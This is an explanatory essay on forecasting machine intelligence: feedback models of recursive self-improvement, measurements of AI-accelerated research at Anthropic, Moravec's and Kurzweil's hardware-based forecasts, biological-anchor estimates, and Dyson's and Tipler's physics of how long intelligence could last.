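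When k equals 1, ability (I) grows exponentially, like compound interest. When k is below 1, ability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Ability reaches infinity in a finite time only when k is above 1, and with these starting values that takes 1/(c(k − 1)) years.

Simple assumptions can lead to a k of 2, even though it may look high. Suppose that designers need two years of thinking to double the speed of a computer, and that they run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so an endless series of doublings fits into four years. In *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein, Matija Franklin and colleagues (2026) credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with first discussing this kind of runaway growth in self-improving AI, in 1985.

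The infinite result shows only that the equation must fail at some point. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, write that in finite natural systems friction normally slows growth long before any singularity, making the growth curve S-shaped. They say nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research. They also call sustained runaway growth a strong assumption and warn that even a machine more capable than large human organisations would not be omnipotent. k may therefore change over time. People who expect an intelligence explosion think k will be above 1 for long enough for machines to far surpass human ability, while sceptics think it will be below 1 from the start or soon afterwards.

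### What could keep k low

Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2017 that science is already a self-improving system, since its discoveries produce better tools for making discoveries. Yet science has progressed at a roughly even pace while the effort put into it has grown exponentially.

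The usual reply is that a discovery in physics does not create more physicists, whereas a better AI model adds directly to the supply of AI researchers, because a company can run thousands of copies. The pace of progress then depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty. Suppose that doubling the machines' ability doubles the research they can do, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, k is about 1.4, and all the later doublings follow within three more years. If each requires three times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.5 times as long, k is about 0.4, and ten doublings take 113 years.

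Researchers also need computers to run their experiments. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If computing power is fixed, doubling the labour then speeds progress by only 46 per cent. With that figure, k in the favourable example above drops from about 1.4 to just under 1, so each doubling takes slightly longer than the last. Modest changes in the assumptions can therefore decide whether there is an explosion. In practice, the supply of computing is not fixed. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, the amount used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. AI may also help to design better chips, but factories and power stations still take years to build.

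The model also treats ability as a single number. A machine might write excellent code and still be poor at choosing which question to study. Vinge himself doubted that speed would be enough, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Chalmers replied to this sort of objection that the argument works without a single thing called intelligence, as long as some capacity helps to produce more of itself and goes along with the other abilities we care about. This answers the logical objection, but only observation can show whether skill at AI research brings the other abilities with it. The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Growth with a k of 1 has a k of 0 if we measure the logarithm of the same quantity. A claim that k is above or below 1 is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster says what I measures.

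### The evidence from Anthropic

AI now does part of the research that produces new AI, so people can begin to measure how much this speeds up AI development. The AI company Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point, but that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This does not mean they do eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that coding agents had at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

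METR has since studied the question inside Anthropic, where its researchers spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, going through internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their main conclusion was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, as Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On benchmarks, the company made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR cautioned that progress on messier tasks, which are harder to grade, might not have sped up as much.

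The main published evidence for this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Progress has probably sped up, but "twice as fast" is a rough figure.

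METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers have become faster will also buy more computing for their experiments, and that AI's share falls below half once this is counted. The point about experiments is compatible with METR's finding about training, because testing ideas for the next model and training a finished one are different uses of computers.

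Outsiders cannot settle the matter because much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. They also cover its analysis of bottlenecks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR reported finding no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration. This finding bears directly on k, but readers have to take it on trust.

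On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. Nicholas Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one, measured against the pace without much help from AI. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. The statement is therefore a forecast, although it comes from people who have seen data that others have not.

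In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an implied speed-up of 1.97, just short of the required doubling, from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

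### What a speed-up shows about k

METR compared two rates of progress. Suppose that each point on the index stands for a fixed percentage gain in ability, so that a steady rise in the score corresponds to a k of 1. If the rise then becomes twice as fast, researchers may have acquired a better tool, which raises c once and leaves the new pace steady, or k may be above 1, in which case the pace will keep increasing. Two rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Even a long series of measurements might not settle the question quickly, since the rows for 1 and 1.1 in the table differ by less than 5 per cent after nine years.

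Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump, at a model called Mythos Preview, and no other change in the pace of progress. Data on unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely than a one-off jump, but they don't show that the pace is still increasing.

Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' ideas, and ideas need experiments as well as labour. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling overall progress at first took four to nine times as much effective labour. It may now take about ten times as much, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. If she is right, AI already helps researchers enormously, which favours a high k, but a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled progress, which favours a low one. The help would have to keep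 growing just to maintain the new pace.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) examines each step of the loop in which better models speed up research and research produces better models. He now thinks that better models add much more research labour than he used to believe. Extra labour has also sped up research without running into a shortage of computing, which counts against economists who expected the scarcest input to limit progress, though a shortage could still appear later. He has only slightly raised his estimate of how much research effort improves models. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, and that an intelligence explosion after it is somewhat more likely but "still could go either way".

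This distinction matters because part of today's acceleration may come from automation that is still spreading. Each task that machines take over speeds up the work, but these gains end once machines do everything. Whether progress then keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of computers depends on k, and nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory under those conditions. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster, even if progress doesn't accelerate after that. In the model, this speedup is a rise in c, which could happen with k well below 1.

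## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

The feedback argument cannot be used to date the arrival of human-level machines. To estimate a date, Moravec and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the computing power of a brain with the computing power that a given sum of money buys. The computing power that sum buys has grown fairly regularly since 1900, so anyone who knows the brain's computing power can estimate when the sum will buy as much.

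That calculation predicts only when the hardware will be available, so both men also had to assume that machine ability would follow. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive.

### From the retina to the 2020s

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power of the whole brain from that of the retina, the nervous tissue at the back of the eye that detects light and picks out edges and movement. Moravec started with the retina because he had spent years writing programs that let robots see, so he knew how to copy its work.

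The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries signals about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, a computer would need 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, to match it.

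Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. His estimate was for an efficient program that would get the same results as the brain by imitating the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two estimates agree. The check is weak because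 nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The comparison also depends on the chess programs of the time, and later ones play as well with far less computing power.

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person, since people were plentiful and cost far less. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The computing power a dollar could buy had doubled every two years after World War II and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every year. He concluded that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s.

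### How much the date depends on the inputs

The step from the retina to the brain is the most doubtful. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec himself later called it a "risky extrapolation" that must serve until something better came along (Moravec, 2003). Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, commented in 1998 that the retina is flat and highly regular, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He also calculated that if groups of neurons in the cortex have about 10¹⁴ links between them and each link carries 100 signals a second, the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

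Moravec replied that a count of signals measures how busy the brain is but is a poor guide to how much useful computing it does. He conceded that his own figure could be too high or too low. The retina might do more computing than ordinary brain tissue of the same size, because vision matters so much to survival, or less, because it has to stay thin and transparent.

Estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain's inner workings are far higher than those for only matching its results. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that copying a brain would take 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ operations a second, depending on the level of biological detail. Grace (2015), who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, calculated that renting hardware equivalent to a brain in 2015 cost about $3 an hour on Moravec's figure and a trillion dollars an hour on the highest of the other estimates.

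The forecast date also depends on the starting point. The last machine in Moravec's data, a personal computer from 1997, gave 119 MIPS per $1,000. His target was about 840,000 times higher, or 19.7 doublings away. The table shows when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing if the doublings continued at a steady pace from there.

| Brain, in operations a second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
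|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | 2013 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 2017 | 2027 | 2036 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2023 | 2036 | 2050 |
| 10¹⁸ (Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest, 2008) | 2030 | 2046 | 2063 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by 3.3 doublings, or three to seven years depending on the doubling time. The method's main attraction is that this shift is surprisingly small. The doubling time matters more, changing the date by about 20 years for Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴. His forecast of the "2020s" fits a doubling time of roughly 14 to 20 months, slower than the yearly doubling he had reported.

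The choice of $1,000 as the price threshold affects the forecast as much as any of these factors. Grace points out that a $1,000 brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour but could earn several hundred times that. She estimates that a machine able to replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million. Raising the threshold to $1 million makes the forecast date ten doublings earlier, or 10 to 20 years.

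### How Moravec's forecasts changed

Moravec made forecasts of this kind for more than thirty years. In the early 1970s he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² switching operations a second. In 1978 he wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that computers were a million times too weak and that the gap could be closed in ten years. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he had stopped expecting anyone to pay for even an AI supercomputer and began to ask when ordinary buyers could afford the hardware.

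Hans Moravec first used the retina to estimate the brain's computing power in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second for the brain. Ten years later he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the figure tenfold. Computing had also been getting cheaper faster than he had expected, so his forecast date for machines to match the brain barely changed.

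| Year of forecast | How far ordinary PCs fell short | When the hardware would arrive | When machines would match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Not given here | $10 million supercomputer before 2010, $1,000 PC by 2030 | Within 50 years |
| 1998 | About 840,000 times | Cheap machines in the 2020s | Within 50 years |
| 1999 | A million times | In 30 or 40 years | By 2040 |
| 2003 | 100,000 times | In 20 or 30 years | Before 2050 |
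| 2008 | 10,000 times | In 20 or 30 years | By 2040 |

In December 1999, Moravec moved the hardware date later in *Rise of the Robots*, allowing 30 or 40 years to close a millionfold gap. A million is about 20 doublings, so he was now assuming one every 18 to 24 months, although the same article reported yearly doubling in the 1990s. The slower assumption was more accurate, judging by a $1,099 laptop he mentioned in an updated version of the article, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). The laptop managed about 10,000 MIPS, which works out to one doubling about every 21 months since the 1997 machine.

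The dates in the last column hardly changed in twenty years, even when the hardware date slipped. In 1998 Moravec allowed about two decades between cheap hardware and machines that could do everything people do. In his 1999 and 2008 forecasts, that gap could be as short as a year or two. In 2003 he also estimated the date without using computer prices. Evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first animals with nervous systems to something like a guppy, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, engineers would need another 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry, which gives 2038. This assumes that the steps that took evolution longest are also the hardest for engineers, but chess and algebra suggest otherwise, since evolution reached them last and computers mastered them early.

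### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil built the same comparison into a theory of history. According to his "law of accelerating returns", each advance in technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress is exponential, and when engineers exhaust one technology, another replaces it. The price of computing kept falling as they moved from electrical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected Moore's law to end by 2020 and some replacement, such as three-dimensional chips, to continue the larger trend. However, a few successful replacements in the past do not guarantee that the next technology will be ready in time.

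Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations a second. In 2001 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match this in 2023. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶. He expected the software to take several years longer than the hardware, and to come largely from scanning brains and working out how they function. He therefore predicted that machines would be able to pass a demanding version of Turing's test in 2029. He put the singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates.

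Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a writer and researcher on AI safety, recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that he questioned this timetable at a talk in about 2004. He asked why the price of computing should keep falling at the old pace for decades after machines had become as clever as people. Machines that thought thousands of times faster could put thousands of years of thought into new chips within a few calendar years. Kurzweil answered that this faster research was what would keep the trend going. In the model of feedback described earlier, his answer amounts to assuming that k stays close to 1, so that better researchers just make up for harder problems. If k were well above 1, the singularity would come much less than 16 years after human-level machines.

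### Does ability follow hardware?

Moravec's best evidence came from his own field. At 1 MIPS, a vision program could follow a white line. At 10 it could follow complex patches of grey, and at 100 it could follow a road. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers mostly worked with about 1 MIPS, because as prices fell they bought cheaper machines, and more of them, instead of more powerful ones. Moravec thought this explained why the field had been disappointing for thirty years. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and computers soon began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

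Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided these tasks because they so obviously needed fast computers. The researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by knowledge, where faster machines might not help. He also asked why, if speed mattered most, funders should not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines reached 100 million MIPS. Ten researchers with the same budget would have enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through all the necessary trial and error. He therefore accepted that labour mattered, but insisted that computing power was the main limit at the time.

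Włodzisław Duch, a Polish specialist in computational intelligence, said that machine intelligence required the right structure as well as speed. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, whose organisers had emphasised how many logical inferences per second their machines would make. The project achieved little.

Yudkowsky made this objection more precise in 2021. He argued that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the second, and they know almost nothing about the third. As knowledge grows, the computing required falls, and at some point it will meet the rising supply. The amount of computing the brain uses is a poor guide to where that point lies, because evolution built the brain by very different means.

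Yudkowsky illustrated the point with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concluded that human-level AI would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the comparison of computing power was no better, and that it seemed better only because we know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy. The analogy shows that a forecast needs more than a resource that brains and computers both use. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss forecasts from computing power entirely, because giving a learning program more computing power has repeatedly made it more capable, and nobody has found a similar relation for watts.

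Several readers thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue in which an invented Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this was probably a misreading. *Mind Children* gave 2010 as the date for a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain, and the relevant section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Christiano was right about the date. But Moravec did sometimes assume, as Yudkowsky charged, that the software would be ready as soon as the hardware was. In the model he sent to Hanson, the thousand researchers succeed in the same year that their machines become powerful enough.

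Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, defended the method itself. The computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thought forecasters should give computing the most weight. Experiments with chess programs partly support him. Modern software would have let the 1995 computer chess champion win with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. But software matters more for harder goals. No affordable amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. New algorithms are valuable partly because they let researchers make good use of computers that would have been wasted on the old ones.

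### What the price of chips has shown

Hardware arrived about when Moravec said it would. Several supercomputers had passed his 1988 figure by the early 2000s, including one that Virginia Tech built for about $6 million by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers. Moravec's 100 million MIPS corresponds to about 30 trillion arithmetic operations a second, by a conversion that Grace takes from Sandberg and Bostrom. In October 2022 Nvidia released a $1,599 graphics card that could do up to 83 trillion operations a second, or about 52 trillion for each $1,000. The card needs a computer around it and reaches its top speed only when doing many similar calculations at once, but neural networks consist of such calculations. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was much too optimistic, since $1,000 bought less than a three-hundredth of the computing he had predicted.

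Grace calculated that, by Moravec's estimate, computing power equal to a brain's had been cheaper to rent than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009. If hardware were nearly all that mattered, she wrote, the robot revolution would already have begun. Moravec had said it would count against his view if machines with as much computing power as a whole brain still lacked particular human or animal skills. When the 2022 graphics card went on sale, no robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a person could. Sufficient hardware therefore does not bring every ability at once, but the missing skills may only have needed better software or more training.

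Moravec also wrongly assumed that AI researchers would have to wait for cheap computers, because nobody would spend a fortune on a machine to do what people already did. In 1998 a reader suggested that it would be worth spending $20 million to prove that human-level AI was possible, and that slightly more might produce a machine able to improve itself. Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay. In the 2020s companies did believe it, and they built giant data centres for AI long before anyone had a human-level machine to sell.

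### Training a mind and running one

Most of that computing has gone into training, which the brain comparison leaves out. A modern AI model has to be trained before anyone can use it, and training takes vastly more computing than any single use. The language model GPT-3, for example, took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. It needs around 350 billion operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so its training used as much computing as producing nearly 300 billion tokens.

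By Moravec's estimate, a brain performs 10²³ operations in about 30 years. Training GPT-3 therefore took roughly as much computing as a young adult's brain has done in its whole life, yet GPT-3 was far from human level. By Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same training equals only two months of a brain's work, which makes GPT-3's limitations less surprising. The computing used in the largest training runs has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. If that growth held through 2026, the largest runs would use around 2 × 10²⁶ operations, equal to nearly 70,000 years of a brain's work by Moravec's estimate or about 350 by Kurzweil's.

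Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he wrote that manufacturers would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, then copy the results into every robot. This is close to how companies now train a model and serve it to millions of users, but he underestimated the scale. A year of computing on one of his factory machines is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventieth of the 2026 figure. His forecast dates also leave out the cost of training, since they depend only on the price of the computer that runs the trained system.

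In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on the number of operations needed to train a "transformative" AI. She estimated that number using several comparisons with biology. The largest estimate, about 10⁴⁵ operations, was the computing done by all animal brains throughout evolution. Others started from one human brain and depended on whether an AI would have to learn tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. She then projected how fast companies would increase their spending, chips would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the computing required. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

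Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that its median was about 20 years too late. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and chip prices. Her main error was about algorithms, the part she said she had studied least. Based mainly on one study of image recognition, she expected them to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but their efficiency had been tripling annually. Combined with the growth in computing, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at her rate and 12 at the actual one. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's revised version of her model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

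This episode partly supports both sides of the earlier dispute. Alexander notes that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computing, as Cotra assumed, and that the radically new method Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. But by the same figures, better algorithms produced almost half of the yearly gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky said nobody could graph that part, and researchers can now do so only because they have several years of data.

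The biological part of the forecast has held up less well. Cotra guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A reader quoted in Alexander's *Open Thread 422* observed that most of these comparisons did not depend on the state of AI in 2020, so they would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

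## How long intelligence could last: calculations from physical law

Moravec and Kurzweil measured a mind by how much computing it does per second, whereas Dyson measured it by how much heat it gives off. He wanted to know whether thinking could go on forever with a limited supply of energy. His answer depends on substrate independence, the idea that a mind can run on different materials, because life would have to move into materials that work in extreme cold.

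When Dyson gave his lectures in 1978, cosmologists thought that gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. If the universe contained enough matter, the expansion would stop and reverse (a closed universe). Otherwise it would continue forever at a falling speed (an open universe). The prevailing view was that life would end either way, from heat in a collapse or from cold in an endless expansion. Dyson agreed that life could not survive a collapse but thought that it could adapt to the cold.

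### Thinking more slowly in the cold

Dyson's calculation starts from what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. Suppose someone copies a living creature, quantum state by quantum state, but reduces every energy in the copy and the temperature of its surroundings by the same factor. Dyson proposed that the copy would be alive and that its life would feel the same to it, but that everything in it would happen more slowly by that factor. A copy built for 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero) instead of our 300 would need ten seconds for a thought that takes us one.

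Quantum mechanics makes Dyson's hypothesis plausible, because a system whose energies are all ten times smaller passes through the same states at a tenth of the speed. Nobody can yet test his claim about how this would feel. Dyson was comparing different lizards, each built for its own temperature, so his rule does not describe what happens when one lizard gets cold. That lizard's metabolism changes exponentially with temperature, much more sharply than under his rule.

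Two results follow. One concerns subjective time, which counts moments of experience instead of seconds. It passes at a rate proportional to temperature T, so a creature at 3 kelvin has one moment for every hundred of ours. The other concerns energy. Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy (disorder), which Dyson called Q, and getting rid of entropy costs less energy at lower temperatures. A colder creature therefore spends less on each moment and also has fewer moments per second, so its power falls with the square of the temperature:

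power = k × f × Q × T²

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and f is set so that one moment passes per second at 300 kelvin. Dyson assumed that a person gives off about 200 watts, which makes Q about 10²³ bits for one human being and 10³³ for humanity. The same person at 3 kelvin would need 0.02 watts.

Halving the temperature doubles the number of moments that a given store of energy can support, so a society that kept cooling might have infinitely many moments on a finite store. Suppose temperature falls with time t as 1/t^a. Subjective time then passes at a rate proportional to 1/t^a, and the society uses energy at a rate proportional to 1/t^(2a). If a rate falls as 1/t^p, its total over all future time is finite when p is greater than 1 and infinite when p is 1 or less. Any a above one half and up to 1 would therefore give endless life on a finite amount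 of energy.

### Waste heat and hibernation

Dyson found that this simple plan fails because a living thing also has to get rid of its heat. In deep space it can do so only by radiation, and the most that a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature. Heat production falls only with the square. As a society cools, it must reach a point where it makes heat faster than it can lose it. Dyson put this lowest temperature at

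T = (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin

where N is the number of electrons in the society's radiators. For humanity's Q and the electrons in the Earth's biosphere, it comes to about 10⁻²¹ kelvin. A society could go lower by becoming simpler or using more matter, but it cannot do either without limit. At a fixed temperature it uses energy at a fixed rate, and in the end the store runs out.

His solution was hibernation, in which a society switches its minds off part of the time but leaves its radiators on to clear the built-up heat. If the share of time spent awake and the temperature both fall in proportion to 1/t^a, subjective time accumulates at a rate proportional to 1/t^(2a), and energy is used at a rate proportional to 1/t^(3a). By the same rule, total subjective time is infinite and total energy use is finite if a is more than one third and no more than one half. Waste heat no longer limits the cooling,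 because the lowest permitted temperature falls as fast as the society's own temperature.

Dyson set a to 3/8 in his example. The table shows the results of his formulas for a society that starts today at 300 kelvin. The last column gives the wavelength at which the society's waste heat is strongest.

| Age of the universe, in years | Temperature, in kelvin | Share of time awake | Thinking done, in years at our pace | Share of energy used | Wavelength of waste heat |
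|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10¹⁰ (now) | 300 | All | None yet | None yet | 0.01 mm |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.3 | A thousandth | 5 × 10¹² | 90% | 1 cm |
| 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.0003 | A millionth | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 99% | 10 m |
| 1.4 × 10³⁴ | 0.0000003 | A billionth | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 99.9% | 10 km |

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as ours would need about 6 × 10³⁷ erg, or 6 × 10³⁰ joules, to last forever. The sun radiates about 3.8 × 10³³ erg a second, so it emits that much energy in about four and a half hours, though Dyson gave the figure as eight. He also estimated that a galaxy's energy could support a society 10²⁴ times more complex than ours.

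Dyson's energy total is so low partly because he counted only the 200 watts that each human body gives off and left out industry. Modern civilisation uses roughly ten times as much energy as its members' bodies do. Including industry would multiply the total but leave it finite, so his main result would stand.

Dyson also wanted his immortals to remember their past. A digital memory made from a finite number of atoms eventually fills up, and he thought immortality was hardly worth having if people had to erase every trace of their origins to make room for new experiences. He suggested storing memories in an analogue quantity instead, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, observers could in principle measure such an angle ever more precisely, so it could hold more digits. The capacity would grow only with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the universe's age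 would add the same small amount.

He found that distant societies could also exchange unlimited information using a finite amount of energy. One link would need about 10⁹ watt-years over all time, as much as a large power station produces in a year. He claimed only that such a system did not obviously contradict known physics, and he had not designed the equipment.

### Life in a collapsing universe

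In a closed universe, the radiation that fills space gets hotter as space contracts, so life would have to run hotter and faster. Dyson calculated that life that stayed close to the temperature of its surroundings would need infinite energy and still experience only a finite number of moments. It could experience infinitely many by heating up faster than its surroundings, but that would also take infinite energy. He wondered whether intelligent beings could break open a closed universe so that part of it escaped the collapse, and said he did not know.

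The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler reached the opposite conclusion about collapse in their book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). Tipler developed the idea into his Omega Point theory, taking the name from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* (2006), the philosopher of science Rüdiger Vaas summarises the claim that a civilisation that had settled the whole of a closed universe could steer its collapse and draw enough energy from it to live for ever in subjective time, although the universe would last only a finite time.

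The energy would come from an uneven collapse. If space shrinks faster in one direction than in another, radiation from the two directions heats up by different amounts, and engines can run on the temperature difference. Tipler therefore differed from Dyson mainly in thinking that the collapse would provide infinite energy, a requirement that Dyson thought ruled out endless life.

Tipler's theory requires a universe that collapses, and life that spreads throughout it in time and controls how it contracts. It also requires signals that keep crossing the whole universe until the end, and a way to store information as temperatures rise without limit. Tipler also argued that the last computers would bring back everyone who had ever lived, which adds an assumption about what those in charge would want. If any one of these assumptions is false, the theory fails. Dyson's scheme requires much less,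 because his society can live on the energy of its own galaxy and does not have to control the universe.

### What a cosmological constant changes

The discovery in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating seemed to rule out collapse, but it also undermined Dyson's scheme. Krauss and Starkman worked out what happens if the cause is a cosmological constant. Space expands exponentially, and every observer has a horizon, then estimated to be about 18 billion light years away, beyond which events can never be seen. Galaxies outside our local supercluster drift towards this horizon and fade. In about 150 billion years the expansion will have stretched their light by a factor of 5,000, and after a little more than two trillion years the light's wavelength will exceed the width of the horizon. This would also end the conversations Dyson imagined between distant galaxies.

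The horizon gives off extremely faint radiation, as the edge of a black hole does, and its temperature never changes. Vaas puts it at about 10⁻²⁹ kelvin. A society cannot stay colder than this without running a refrigerator, which takes energy. Hibernation no longer helps once the temperature has stopped falling, because every waking moment then uses the same amount of energy, and a finite store can supply only a finite number of them.

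This limit is very far off. On the schedule in the table, a society would reach 10⁻²⁹ kelvin when the universe was around 10⁹⁴ years old, after about 5 × 10³¹ years' worth of thinking at our pace. Krauss and Starkman wrote that their limits might be of more philosophical than practical interest. Later writers on existential risk cared more about how much life such a span could hold than about whether the span was endless.

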